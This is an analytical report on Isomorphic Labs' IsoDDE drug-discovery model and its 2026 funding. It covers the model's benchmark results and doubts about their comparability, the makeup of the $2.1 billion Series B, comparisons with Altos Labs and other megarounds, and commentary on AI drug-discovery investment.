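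Drugs usually attach in a hollow on the protein's surface. Some hollows, called cryptic pockets, open only when a molecule binds there, so they don't appear in a structure of the protein alone. If IsoDDE could find these reliably, chemists could target proteins that now seem to have nowhere for a drug to attach.

Isomorphic's best example is cereblon, a protein that helps cells get rid of damaged proteins. For 15 years, chemists had believed that cereblon had one main site where drugs could bind, the one where thalidomide binds. Then an experimental group found a second, hidden pocket. Given only cereblon's amino acid sequence, IsoDDE located both sites. When Isomorphic added the two drugs, IsoDDE placed each within 0.4 ångströms of its measured position.

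IsoDDE's average result on hidden pockets is much less impressive. Its precision-recall score was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for P2Rank, a free program. These scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model finds the parts of a protein that touch a drug without flagging other parts. They tend to be lower when there is less to find, so the 0.17 isn't directly comparable with the 0.75 for pockets in general. But it is low enough that the cereblon result looks like one of the better cases, and Isomorphic already knew the answer when it chose that example.

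### The dispute over secret methods

Outside scientists were impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who builds open versions of AlphaFold, told *Nature* that it was "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He singled out the results on unfamiliar molecules. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that the results had seemed far beyond those of other groups.

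AlQuraishi complained that "we know nothing of the details". DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 openly and AlphaFold 3 with restrictions on its use. With IsoDDE, Isomorphic released neither the models nor enough detail for anyone to rebuild them. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and said the company had no plans to explain how. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, credited many small improvements and some large changes in the models' design. He said the training data included public and synthetic data, as well as licensed data where the company could get it.

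Isomorphic has an obvious reason to keep its method private, since it plans to make money from drugs and publishing the method would help competitors design the same ones. Other companies, including Chai Discovery, Nabla Bio and Iambic, also keep their best models private. But secrecy makes it harder to judge whether the scores are real and how long the lead will last.

#### Are the scores real?

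A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the answers, or very similar ones. Pat Walters, who has worked in computational drug discovery for decades, told Endpoints News that this leakage happens very easily with affinity models and that Isomorphic had not described how it separated its training and test data.

The version of the technical report that Genesis Molecular AI quotes does contain some of this information. Isomorphic used only affinity data from before 2023. For the FEP+ 4 and OpenFE tests, it also removed any training protein whose sequence was at least 90% identical to one in the test. It did not do this for CASP16. Either Walters wanted more detail, or he missed this information, or the company added it later.

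The 90% rule is the usual standard, but it is loose. Pandit and colleagues at Stanford showed this with STORM, a deliberately simple affinity model that uses no three-dimensional structures. STORM learns from past measurements which molecules tend to bind to which proteins, and it trains in under half an hour on one graphics processor. It did about as well as Boltz-2 on all three affinity tests that Isomorphic used. The group applied a 90% rule like Isomorphic's for FEP+ 4 and OpenFE, but for CASP16 it removed only the exact pairs of protein and drug that appear in the test.

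The Stanford group also tested a version of the model that received information about the drug but not the protein. It reached a correlation of 0.51 on OpenFE, compared with 0.58 for the full model. This is a problem for these benchmarks, because a good deal of the score comes from general features of potent drugs. IsoDDE scored 0.73, so it must have some further advantage, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that comes from better modeling of binding and how much from extra data. Pandit and colleagues therefore decided that IsoDDE's scores could not be compared with those of other models.

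Ramy Farid, the chief executive of Schrödinger, also objected to the affinity results. He said the report gave too little detail about its comparison with physics-based methods and "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". Farid has a commercial interest, because Schrödinger sells FEP+, the software that Isomorphic claims IsoDDE beats, but the tiny margin on OpenFE suggests that his objection had some merit.

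Isomorphic could settle much of this without giving away its methods. Outsiders could send it proteins and drugs whose structures and affinities they had measured but not published, and check its predictions. Researchers already run contests this way. As amorehead pointed out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, outside researchers cannot verify the claims without such a test or some form of access to the model.

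#### How long will the lead last?

This question matters more to investors. If IsoDDE's advantage comes mainly from private data, rivals will need similar deals with drug companies to match it, whereas they can work out better algorithms or more careful uses of public data on their own.

Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, suspected that private data had helped. He noted that Isomorphic had been trying to get access to drug companies' private structures and that nobody could tell how much these had contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was making large gains with public data. Corso leads a competitor of Isomorphic, but later results mostly support his view.

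In July 2026 the OpenDDE Project at Aureka AI Research released an open model, described in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). The team trained it on public data, using measured structures only up to September 2021. It got 70.0% right on the FoldBench antibody test, compared with 47.9% for AlphaFold 3 and 75.6% for IsoDDE. If both groups scored the test the same way, an open project closed about four-fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE within five months. The team slightly exaggerates when it advertises "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, since it acknowledges a remaining gap when discussing its results. The model also doesn't predict affinity yet.

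Genesis had caught up with IsoDDE on affinity prediction by November. It reported correlations of 0.86 on FEP+ 4, 0.74 on OpenFE and 0.77 on CASP16 for its model Ruby, each 0.01 or 0.02 above IsoDDE. Those differences are too small to show that Ruby is better. Genesis used some private data. It also checked public databases against the patents and papers they came from, and found many errors. In one case, both of the main databases listed 885 measurements under the wrong protein because the two proteins had similar names. Genesis removed or withheld 8.4% of its data after these checks, and published the remaining public data for anyone to use.

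Isomorphic has presumably improved IsoDDE since February, and Jaderberg said the company already had other versions, trained on different data, for work with its partners. So it may still be ahead. But a published lead that rivals can close in five to nine months is a poor reason to value a drug company highly when a drug takes ten years to develop. The lead is worth something only if the company uses it to design drugs that others can't, and then takes them through trials.

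### From binding to a working drug

The affinity benchmarks use molecules that other chemists chose, made and measured years ago. In a live project, chemists try new molecules on proteins they may know little about, and predictions get worse. Genesis tested this with data from its projects with the drug company Incyte, including 22,036 measurements on five targets. Ruby's correlation was 0.59, well below its scores on the public benchmarks, and Boltz-2's was 0.45. Pandit and colleagues found a steeper drop when they tested models on recent additions to a public database, covering 278 proteins. Boltz-2 scored 0.30 and STORM scored 0.35.

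Isomorphic has not published a comparable figure for its own projects. IsoDDE and Ruby score almost the same on the public tests, so a similar drop is a sensible guess.

Laboratory data can make up for part of the shortfall. When Genesis adjusted Ruby's predictions using earlier measurements from the same project, the correlation rose to 0.70. This suggests that the models work best alongside a chemistry laboratory, so a company like Isomorphic will still have to pay for one.

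Tight binding is also only one of the properties a drug needs. Isomorphic called the February results a preview of a subset of IsoDDE's abilities, so it may well have models for the other properties, but it gave no scores for them. Jaderberg has said that the company's stated ambition of solving all diseases will take "half a dozen AlphaFolds", each for a different part of the problem, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*.

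None of these benchmarks tests whether a drug acts on the right protein, so high scores are of little use in predicting whether it will succeed in Phase 2. IsoDDE may be worth more than a promising research tool mainly because it could help chemists find drugs for targets that have strong evidence behind them but have so far resisted their efforts.

The next evidence should come from the laboratory, well before any trial. Isomorphic could report how many molecules its chemists had to make before they found a good one, and how that compares with projects that didn't use IsoDDE. Genesis admits that its own tests can't measure this, because they only rank molecules that chemists had already chosen to make. Isomorphic said in its announcement that IsoDDE was in daily use across its projects, but included no laboratory results for a molecule designed with it.

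## May 2026: the $2.1 billion round and its place among the largest

Isomorphic raised its next round three months after it published IsoDDE's scores. On May 8, 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) that the company was in advanced talks to raise more than $2 billion. On May 12, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $2.1 billion Series B. Thrive Capital led the round, as it had the $600 million Series A in March 2025. Alphabet and its venture fund GV invested again, and four other investors joined them.

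### The seven investors

| Investor | What it is | Owner or backer | In the 2025 round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrive Capital | Venture firm that mostly backs internet and software companies | Private | Yes, as leader |
| Alphabet | Google's parent, which controls Isomorphic | Listed company | Yes |
| GV | Venture capital fund | Alphabet | Yes |
| CapitalG | Fund for more mature companies | Alphabet | No |
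| MGX | Technology investor | Abu Dhabi | No |
| Temasek | Investment company | Singapore | No |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | Venture capital fund for British AI companies | UK government | No |

Hassabis called the round "a massive vote of confidence from a diverse group of top-tier international investors", but the group is less diverse than it looks. Three of the seven investors are Alphabet or funds that belong to it, including CapitalG, which Isomorphic counted among its new investors. Governments own or back another three. Thrive, which already held shares, is the only private investor outside Alphabet.

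A round led by an existing shareholder is usually weaker evidence of demand than one led by a new investor. A higher price for new shares also raises the paper value of the shares Thrive bought in 2025. But Thrive had spent a year watching the company as a shareholder, and it could have declined to lead again if it disliked what it saw.

The British government probably contributed very little of the round. Its fund, launched a month earlier, has £500 million, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The government doesn't disclose individual sums, but UK Government's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* puts its typical investment at £1 million to £10 million. Even £10 million would be about 0.6% of the round. Sovereign AI (2026) also offered Isomorphic access to government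 supercomputers and help with visas. The fund exists partly to keep AI companies in Britain, so officials could provide all this support without judging whether Isomorphic's drugs will work.

Temasek had already backed AI drug discovery, investing $90 million in BenevolentAI in 2019, three and a half years before that company's eczema drug failed.

MedCity News noted that none of the backers is a traditional biotech investor. GV is a partial exception because it also backs LifeMine, which searches fungal genomes for drugs. But GV belongs to Alphabet, so no independent biotech specialist invested in the round.

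### What the money is for

Isomorphic said it would use the money to develop and run IsoDDE, expand its drug programs and move them toward human trials, and hire specialists in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical development. It did not say how much would go to each.

The cost of early trials can't explain a round this large. Isomorphic had 17 active drug programs, according to Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*. Sertkaya and colleagues' averages for preclinical testing and Phase 1 come to $18.9 million per drug, so taking all 17 through both stages would cost:

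17 × $18.9 million ≈ $321 million

That is about 15% of the round. Adding a Phase 2 trial for every one of them, which is more than any company should expect to need, brings the total to $678 million, or about a third. These averages are in 2018 dollars and leave out the cost of finding the molecules in the first place, so the real bill would be higher. Even so, much of the $2.1 billion must be for computing, data, staff and later trials, or simply for not having to raise money again soon. (The company did raise again six months later, so it can't have been only the last of these.)

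### What Isomorphic withheld

The announcement did not specify a valuation, the size of Alphabet's contribution, or any drug, disease or trial date. In January, Hassabis had moved the date for the first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to Buntz.

Hassabis said Isomorphic had shown that its approach was "fundamentally sound", and Jaderberg said IsoDDE was "identifying viable candidates with unprecedented speed". Neither executive gave a number that an outsider could check.

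The investors presumably saw more than this in private. If so, the round is indirect evidence that Isomorphic's unpublished results are good. But that evidence is hard to weigh, because Hassabis's record and Alphabet's backing could also have persuaded them to invest.

### How much came from Alphabet?

Bloomberg reported in October that Alphabet had supplied a large part of the May round, according to Dong's (董) article *估值至少达400亿美元* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At the time of the round, Hassabis had declined to disclose Alphabet's stake or Isomorphic's valuation.

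This claim is secondhand, and "a large part" is vague. It is plausible, though, because Alphabet has kept firm control of the company. In August it still held at least 75% of the shares and voting rights, according to Buntz (2026), in *The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026*.

The 75% figure probably comes from the UK company register, where a company must list anyone who holds more than a quarter of its shares or votes. The register sorts these holders into bands, and the top band starts at 75%, so Alphabet's actual stake could be 76% or 95%. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited* shows that Alphabet was the only holder on the register in December 2025, before the round.

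Alphabet's control doesn't prove that it paid for much of the round. At a high enough valuation, outsiders could have put in all $2.1 billion and received only a small share of the company. But it does allow a rough minimum for the valuation. If everyone except Alphabet owns at most a quarter of Isomorphic, the company must be valued at no less than four times what the others paid in May:

- If outsiders supplied all $2.1 billion, the valuation was at least $8.4 billion.
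- If they supplied half, it was at least $4.2 billion.

Thrive's older shares push these minimums up a little, and the real valuation could be several times higher.

Alphabet's share of the round also affects how strongly it indicates demand from outside investors. If Alphabet and its two funds supplied 40% of the money, outsiders put in $1.26 billion, still more than the roughly $1 billion that Xaira launched with. If they supplied 80%, outsiders put in only $420 million, the size of a large but fairly ordinary megaround, and the round ranks as the second-largest in biotech history only because of the parent company's money.

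Alphabet's own investment is still some evidence, because Alphabet can see IsoDDE's internal results and chose to invest more. But it has funded Isomorphic since 2021 and might well have kept doing so whatever outsiders thought.

### $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion?

The two rounds announced by May 2026 add up to $2.7 billion:

$0.6 billion + $2.1 billion = $2.7 billion

But many reports in May put the total at about $2.6 billion. Buntz used that figure without explaining it, and by August he was using $2.7 billion. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) gives $7.7 billion for all three rounds through November, which also leaves $2.7 billion for the first two.

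Rounding could explain the difference only if Isomorphic had rounded both sums up, say from $2.06 billion and $580 million. Alternatively, some of the $600 million may have arrived late or not at all. Isomorphic issued new shares in March and August 2025, which would fit a payment in two parts, but Endole's listing gives no amounts. There is no good evidence for either explanation, and the lower figure is most likely a mistake that other reporters copied.

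More importantly, an unknown part of the $2.7 billion that reports call "outside capital" came from Isomorphic's owner, Alphabet. Alphabet and GV took part in the 2026 round, and BioCentury's *Isomorphic's $600M funding among four megarounds* (2025) records that they also took part in the first.

The total also leaves out what Alphabet spent before 2025. Isomorphic's net assets grew by £110 million in 2024, according to Endole. Because the company was losing money, the increase almost certainly came from more Alphabet funding.

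### Second-largest by which count?

BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026) and the data company PitchBook ranked the May round second among private biotech rounds, behind the $3 billion that Altos Labs announced in 2022. The table compares Isomorphic's round with other large rounds since then.

| Company and round | Announced | Sum | Stage at the time | Paid at once or in stages? |
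|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs, Series C | November 2026 | $5 billion | Preclinical | Not disclosed |
| Altos Labs, launch | January 2022 | $3 billion | Early research | "Committed"; schedule not disclosed |
| Isomorphic Labs, Series B | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Preclinical | Not disclosed |
| Xaira Therapeutics, launch | April 2024 | Over $1 billion | No drug in trials | "Committed"; schedule not disclosed |
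| Earendil Labs, several rounds | March 2026 | $787 million | Drugs in trials | Total of several rounds |
| Isomorphic Labs, Series A | March 2025 | $600 million | Preclinical | Not disclosed |
| NewLimit, Series C | June 2026 | $435 million | Preclinical | Not disclosed |
| Beeline Medicines, Series A | April and June 2026 | $426.3 million | Phase 2 | $300 million, then $126.3 million |
| Chai Discovery, Series C | July 2026 | $400 million | Platform and early drugs | Not disclosed |
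| Corxel, Series D | January 2026 | Up to $287 million | Phase 2 | Only $7.5 million documented |

According to BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026), the May round was nearly five times the size of the next-largest in the first half of 2026, NewLimit's. European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* (2026) reports that it made up £1.55 billion of the £2.05 billion in venture capital that UK biotech raised in the second quarter. Britain took 61% of Europe's biotech investment that quarter, but its share would have been under 30% without Isomorphic.

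Technology investors are used to rounds larger than $2.1 billion. When Xaira launched in 2024, Medical Design Sourcing's *Xaira’s $1 billion launch one of the biggest recent biotech funding rounds* found that the largest rounds of the previous year were mostly in chips, AI and data centers. Vantage, a data center company, had raised $6.4 billion. This may help explain how Isomorphic, whose backers come from technology, raised so much more than other biotechs.

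Isomorphic's rank depends on which companies a list includes. Buntz's August ranking of the best-funded biotechs omits it because he includes only independent companies, and Alphabet owns most of Isomorphic. His top company, Rakuten Medical, had raised $809 million in total, well under half of what Isomorphic raised in May alone. A list could arguably leave out Altos instead, because it began more like a research institute than a drug company. Among companies that mainly use AI to design drugs, Isomorphic's May round would have ranked first.

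Altos's $3 billion, like Xaira's $1 billion, was what BioWorld called "committed funding". If Altos has drawn less than $2.1 billion of it, Isomorphic may have received more cash from its May round. Nobody outside the two companies can check this, because neither has published a payment schedule.

BioSpace counted the January financing of Corxel, which is developing a weight-loss pill, at $287 million, the fifth-largest of the half-year. Corxel had announced a package of "up to" $287 million, but Buntz could document only $7.5 million of it, so he counted that amount.

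Some announced rounds also take a long time to close. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Retro Biosciences, a longevity company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was raising $1 billion to fund trials of three drugs. Retro announced a first closing in May 2026 but didn't give the amount. Buntz could document only $180 million of funding over the company's history, so Retro isn't in the table.

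US consumer prices rose by roughly a sixth between early 2022 and May 2026, so Altos's $3 billion is worth about $3.5 billion in 2026 money. This widens its lead over Isomorphic's $2.1 billion.

In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion Series C, which moved Altos to second place and the May round to third.

### Altos Labs, the closest precedent

Altos is the best available comparison for Isomorphic because it also raised billions before it had a drug. It set out to reverse disease by making old cells behave like young ones.

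The idea goes back to 2006, when the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an ordinary adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. If a patient's skin or liver cells became stem cells, they would stop working as skin or liver and might form tumors. Researchers therefore try to switch on such genes only briefly, hoping that the cell loses some signs of age but keeps its identity. In laboratories, this technique, called partial reprogramming, has restored youthful features to skin cells from 90-year-olds and strengthened the muscles of sick mice.

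MIT Technology Review (2021) broke the news of Altos four months before the company launched. Altos was offering university scientists very high salaries and freedom to pursue "unfettered blue-sky research" at new institutes in California, Britain and Japan. People briefed by the company had heard that Jeff Bezos was an investor, and the magazine confirmed that the billionaire Yuri Milner and his wife Julia had invested.

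Altos officially launched in January 2022 under Hal Barron, formerly chief scientific officer of the drug company GSK. Yamanaka joined too. The company didn't publish a full list of its investors, according to GEN, but Fierce Biotech's *Altos bursts out of stealth with $3B, a dream team C-suite* named ARCH, which later co-founded Xaira, as one of them.

In May 2026, more than four years later, PitchBook's Ben Zercher told MedCity News that Altos had still not disclosed a molecule or clinical program. That month, Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* quoted a magazine feature that said Altos was working on the kidney, heart and liver, and that competitors regarded it as a "black box". Longevity.Technology's *Is Altos Labs gearing up for clinical trials?* reported that Altos had also hired Joan Mannick, who has long experience running clinical trials,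 to steer its research toward treatments.

Life Biosciences, a much smaller company than Altos, reached patients first. It has begun a human trial of partial reprogramming for optic nerve damage. Buntz could document $238 million of funding for it, about a twelfth of what Altos launched with. The comparison is a little unfair to Altos, which is studying whole organs while Life Biosciences chose one narrow use, but it does show that the size of a round doesn't reliably predict which company will reach the clinic first.

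Altos has gone four years without a named drug, but that doesn't mean it has failed. Preclinical testing alone takes more than two and a half years on average, and Altos started at an earlier stage, with basic biology. Outsiders, though, have almost no way to tell slow progress from no progress. An ordinary biotech has to show results every couple of years to persuade the next investors, and some of those results become public. A company with $3 billion can go a long time without doing this. A very large round can therefore leave people who aren't shareholders with less evidence about a company.

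At launch, Altos pointed to published papers that supported its theory. Zercher said this was more preclinical direction than Isomorphic had given. But Isomorphic has the easier task and should name a drug sooner. It designs molecules, often for proteins its partners have already chosen, whereas Altos still has to find out whether making cells younger treats any human disease.

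## How commentators read the round in May and June 2026

Isomorphic had published so little about its drugs that commentators in May and June 2026 had to interpret the round itself. On the day of the announcement, James Waldron presented it in Fierce Biotech's *Alphabet's AI biotech Isomorphic Labs bags $2.1B series B* as proof that "big money is still available for AI drug development". Galen Growth, a market-data firm, went further and argued that investors now believed AI could industrialize drug discovery, not merely assist with it.

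### The case for optimism

This view has decent support. BioSpace noted that Isomorphic's round went against the shift toward later-stage drugs. The company raised three and a half times as much as it had the year before, even though it had not yet started its first trial. It would probably have struggled to raise money if investors had given up on platform companies after Recursion and BenevolentAI.

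Drug companies were buying this kind of technology too. GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* reports that, around the same time, Incyte expanded its work with Genesis Molecular AI, and Pfizer got early access to an antibody-design model from Chai Discovery, plus a version trained on Pfizer's own data. These buyers employ scientists who can check a model's predictions in the laboratory, so their interest is some evidence that the technology works. But the advertised sums overstate that interest. Alnylam's deal with Inceptive, which uses AI to design RNA medicines, is worth up to $2 billion, but only $30 million of that (1.5%) is upfront.

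Dov Gertz, who runs the AI drug-design company Converge Bio, argued that anyone who waits for the first FDA approval has probably missed the best time to get involved. He also warned that a molecule designed by generative AI wouldn't reach patients for another seven years. He presumably meant as an approved medicine, since some are already in trials. Both claims could be true, but an investor who takes his advice must be able to wait most of a decade.

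The biotech and AI analyst Andrii Buvailo offered two explanations for the round on LinkedIn, which GEN quotes. Thrive and Alphabet may be so convinced by Isomorphic's technology and partnerships that they want to lock in their ownership before clinical results change the price. Alternatively, the valuations of AI drug companies may no longer depend on clinical proof at all.

The first explanation fits Thrive better than Alphabet, which already controlled the company and could have paid for the whole round itself. If Alphabet was sure the price was about to jump, selling shares to outsiders was an expensive choice. It may have wanted outside investors to share the risk or set a price for the company.

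We can't tell from the round which explanation is right for Thrive, because an investor with good private information and one who was simply excited would both have invested.

The February results support Hassabis's claim that Isomorphic had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound" if he meant that the company's models predict structures and binding better than earlier ones. European Biotechnology Magazine's *Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1B for AI-enabled drug discovery drive* pointed to those results under the heading "Validating the platform". But the company had no evidence from patients that its models lead to better medicines, if that was what he meant.

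In its press release, Isomorphic Labs also called the round "further validation" of its progress. This is a bit circular, because investors judge progress partly by what the company tells them. The investors quoted in the release talked mostly about people. Joshua Kushner of Thrive said his conviction in the team had deepened as it built the drug design engine, and Krishna Yeshwant of GV called the team "unmatched". Neither mentioned a result for a particular drug. They may still have seen some, as press releases are a poor guide to why anyone invests.

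### Zercher's "healthy split"

Ben Zercher of PitchBook told BioSpace that Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo" seemed to exempt Isomorphic from the trend toward "clinical specificity". On this view, Isomorphic could raise a large round even if the market was hard for everyone else.

Zercher also thought this was probably good for the industry. He told MedCity News that technology investors can fund the largest and riskiest preclinical companies, such as Isomorphic and Altos, so specialist biotech investors can put their money into the rest of the field instead of concentrating it in one preclinical company. Those specialists do back AI companies, but they ask for more evidence first, which he called "a good thing".

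The part about risk is convincing. Alphabet made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, so it could lose the entire $2.1 billion without much trouble, while a loss a tenth that size could ruin a biotech fund. Isomorphic also probably didn't take much money away from other biotechs. Even Thrive's healthcare investments include OpenEvidence, an AI search engine for doctors. Without Isomorphic, Thrive would probably have invested in another technology company.

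Technology investors don't carry all of the risk, since three of the backers are state-owned or state-backed. The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab* pointed out how odd it was for a British fund for young companies to back one that Google's parent already owned. A failure could also hurt other companies, because Isomorphic is the best known in AI drug discovery. If its first drugs disappoint, smaller companies may find it harder to raise money, whatever their own results.

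The two kinds of investor also overlap more than Zercher suggests. ARCH, a venture firm known mainly for biotech, helped fund both Xaira and Altos, and Altos is one of his two examples of a bet for technology money. So some specialists will fund a preclinical platform on a huge scale, at least when they help create it.

The investors GEN interviewed did not all ask for clinical results. Jory Bell of Playground Global cared most about a company's data. Jim Tananbaum of Foresite Capital, which backs Xaira, wanted to see AI tackle problems that had been intractable, such as neurological disease. Rohan Ganesh of Obvious Ventures came closest to Zercher's description, saying that an accurate model is "meaningless" if it doesn't change how fast drugs move through the clinic or how often they succeed.

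### Did the backers know biotech?

Zercher acknowledged that traditional biotech investors, which the round lacked, bring a level of scientific scrutiny that technology investors may not. None of the seven backers invests mainly in biotech, but that doesn't mean none of them could judge a drug program.

GV has invested in drug companies for years. In 2019 it led the first funding round of Verve Therapeutics, which was developing gene-editing treatments for heart disease, and Eli Lilly bought Verve in 2025. Yeshwant, who spoke for GV in the press release, is a physician. Temasek invests in many industries and has put large sums into medicines. It bought shares in BioNTech in June 2020, months before a trial showed its Covid-19 vaccine worked. It also backed BenevolentAI, so its record is mixed, as is common for biotech investors.

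No independent biotech specialist invested in the round, but the reasons may have had nothing to do with Isomorphic's science. Many biotech venture funds manage less than $1 billion and spread it over 20 or more companies. A $50 million investment would be large for such a fund but would have covered only 2.4% of the round. Specialists also like a say in when a company is sold or listed, and Alphabet had enough votes to overrule all other shareholders.

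### $2.1 billion and no named drug

Other commentators were more concerned about the lack of a drug than the absence of specialists. European Biotechnology Magazine noted that Isomorphic had yet to reveal its targets, the first diseases it would try to treat and the types of drug it was developing. Zercher said that Isomorphic and Altos had both given "far less transparency than is standard" for biotechs raising large rounds. A CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia had already called Isomorphic "secretive" after its 2025 round.

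The newsletter Analytics Drift complained that the press release buried the delay to the first human trial. The newsletter called the science credible, but expected that trial either to validate five years of bold claims or to force "a serious recalibration". The trial will probably do neither, since even a good Phase 1 result would not show whether the drug helps patients.

Companies have a good argument for keeping their targets secret. Finrow and Klowden (2026) explain in *Blazing new paths for biotech* that once a company publishes good clinical data on a new target, a dozen others start working on the same one. At one point, more than 200 programs targeted PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that help tumors hold off the immune system. AI has made copying easier, because a rival can use it to design a different molecule that does the same job without infringing the patent. Chinese companies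 can then often test their version faster and more cheaply, and may reach the market first.

Finrow and Klowden give Variant Bio as an example of a company that avoids this. It looks for new targets in the DNA of isolated populations and files its patents as late as it can. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so filing late keeps the target hidden for longer. The patent also expires later, but somebody else might file first.

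Some companies are much more secretive. OODA Loop's *U.S. Biotechs Are Keeping More Secrets to Beat Copycats in China* excerpts a news report about Breakthru Medicine, a cancer company whose founder, Steve Potts, won't pitch to venture firms or present at conferences. He takes money only from universities and a few rich people he trusts. An ordinary biotech this secretive would give up most of the usual sources of funding. Isomorphic kept its targets from the public and still raised $2.1 billion, probably because investors already trusted Hassabis and Alphabet.

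The argument may apply less well to Isomorphic's partnered programs, because Isomorphic doesn't decide alone what to disclose about them. Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have their own reasons to hide what they are working on, and MedCity News notes that all three have kept their targets confidential.

For Isomorphic's own programs, the argument is strongest if the company has found a way to drug a protein that chemists had given up on. Rivals may already know that the protein matters, but they don't know that it has a usable pocket, and the target's name could be enough to send them looking for one. But the rush that Finrow and Klowden describe starts when a target has clinical data. Isomorphic had none, so a rival copying it in May would have taken nearly as big a risk as Isomorphic.

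Isomorphic could also have published figures without naming any target, such as how many programs had a molecule ready for the safety tests that come before a trial, or how many molecules its chemists usually make before they find one. Jaderberg has said that the company's work "isn't about developing therapeutics for a particular indication or target", and that it is building a general engine for any disease. That is a reasonable excuse for not talking about one drug, but it makes figures for all its programs more important, and Isomorphic didn't give those either.

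Other companies have found ways to prove their models without revealing their drugs. In February, Inductive Bio, which Obvious Ventures backs, came first in a blind contest to predict the properties of unseen compounds from real drug programs, including how the body absorbs them and breaks them down.

### What one round can prove

Waldron's statement is literally true, because investors did put a lot of money into AI drug development. But Isomorphic's round is a very poor guide to whether other companies could raise similar sums, because Isomorphic had advantages that almost no other company has.

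A rough calculation shows how little the round reveals. Suppose investors are either open to preclinical AI drug companies in general, or open only to those with a parent like Alphabet, and that the two seem equally likely beforehand. Say Isomorphic had a 90% chance of raising its money in the first case and a 70% chance in the second. Its success then raises the probability that investors are open in general from 50% to only 56%:

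0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 0.56

Now imagine an AI company with no rich parent and no drug in trials that raises $300 million from investors new to it. Say the chance of that is 30% if investors are open in general and 5% if they aren't:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86

These percentages are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values. A round one-seventh the size can be much better evidence about the market if it would be surprising in a bad market. By the same reasoning, a failed round for Isomorphic would have been more informative than a successful one. With these numbers, failure would have cut the probability from 50% to 25%.

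Rounds led by new investors in companies without a giant parent would help show what investors think of AI drug discovery. The companies should still be preclinical, because one with good Phase 2 data can raise money whatever investors think of AI. The evidence would be stronger if specialist investors took part and the cash had been received, not just promised. The number of rounds and their median size are more useful than the total, which one company can distort, as Isomorphic did in Britain.

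Alphabet's part in the round weakens the evidence further. Suppose a company worth $10 billion raises money at a pre-money valuation of $20 billion. An outsider who invests $1 billion gets one twenty-first of the shares. The company is now worth $11 billion, including the new cash, so those shares are worth about $524 million and the outsider has lost about $476 million.

Now suppose the buyer already owns 90% of the company. It overpays by as much, but nearly all of the extra value goes to the existing shareholders, and the buyer holds most of their shares. Its stake rises to 90.5% of a company worth $11 billion, or about $9.95 billion. Before the round it had $9 billion in shares and $1 billion in cash, so it has lost only $48 million, a tenth of what the outsider lost.

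An owner like Alphabet can therefore accept a very high price at little cost to itself, so its participation is poor evidence that the price was right. By investing, Alphabet shows that it thinks more research is worth paying for, because Isomorphic will spend the cash whatever the price. But Alphabet also has reasons to invest that no outsider shares, such as keeping control and protecting its earlier investment.

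Thrive's decision is more informative. It owned at most a quarter of the company, and probably much less, so overpaying would have cost it nearly as much as it would have cost a new investor. In November two new investors, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led Isomorphic's Series C, though the company said Alphabet again made a "significant investment". The amounts Isomorphic's competitors raised are evidence of whether outsiders would also lead a round for an AI drug company that Alphabet didn't own.

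## Money for AI drug discovery across 2026

Overall biotech funding recovered in 2026, so AI companies would probably have raised more than in 2025 even without excitement about AI. According to BioPharma Dive (2026), at least 68 biotechs raised more than $9.1 billion in venture capital in the first half, the highest first-half total since the start of 2022. About 76% of the money came in megarounds. Forty-two of the rounds, or about two-thirds, went to companies that already had a drug in human trials.

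BioPharma Dive counts only companies backed by at least one of 26 venture firms. Its total includes Isomorphic's May round, presumably because one or more of those firms took part. That round made up 23% of the total. The other companies raised about $7.0 billion, and 69% of that still came in megarounds.

BioCentury counted more broadly and found 366 rounds in the same six months. The 14 that reached $200 million brought in $6.1 billion, nearly a third of all the money, so the total must have been around $19 billion. That was 22% more than a year earlier, according to BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026), an increase of roughly $3.4 billion. Isomorphic accounts for $1.5 billion of the increase, because it raised $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $600 million a year earlier.

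Investment boomed, but the number of companies receiving it did not. The number of funding rounds slipped from 371 to 366, compared with 663 in the first half of 2021.

Much of the money was unrelated to AI. Wu (2026) reported in *Cancer, immune drugmakers dominate VC funding so far in 2026* that a little over $3.9 billion of BioPharma Dive's total went to companies working on cancer and immune diseases. Isomorphic works in both fields, but the figure can't include its round. Companies in both fields count toward each field's total, and Isomorphic's $2.1 billion alone would have accounted for the whole immune total of about $2.1 billion. Roughly half of the money that went to other companies therefore went to these two fields, which investors know well.

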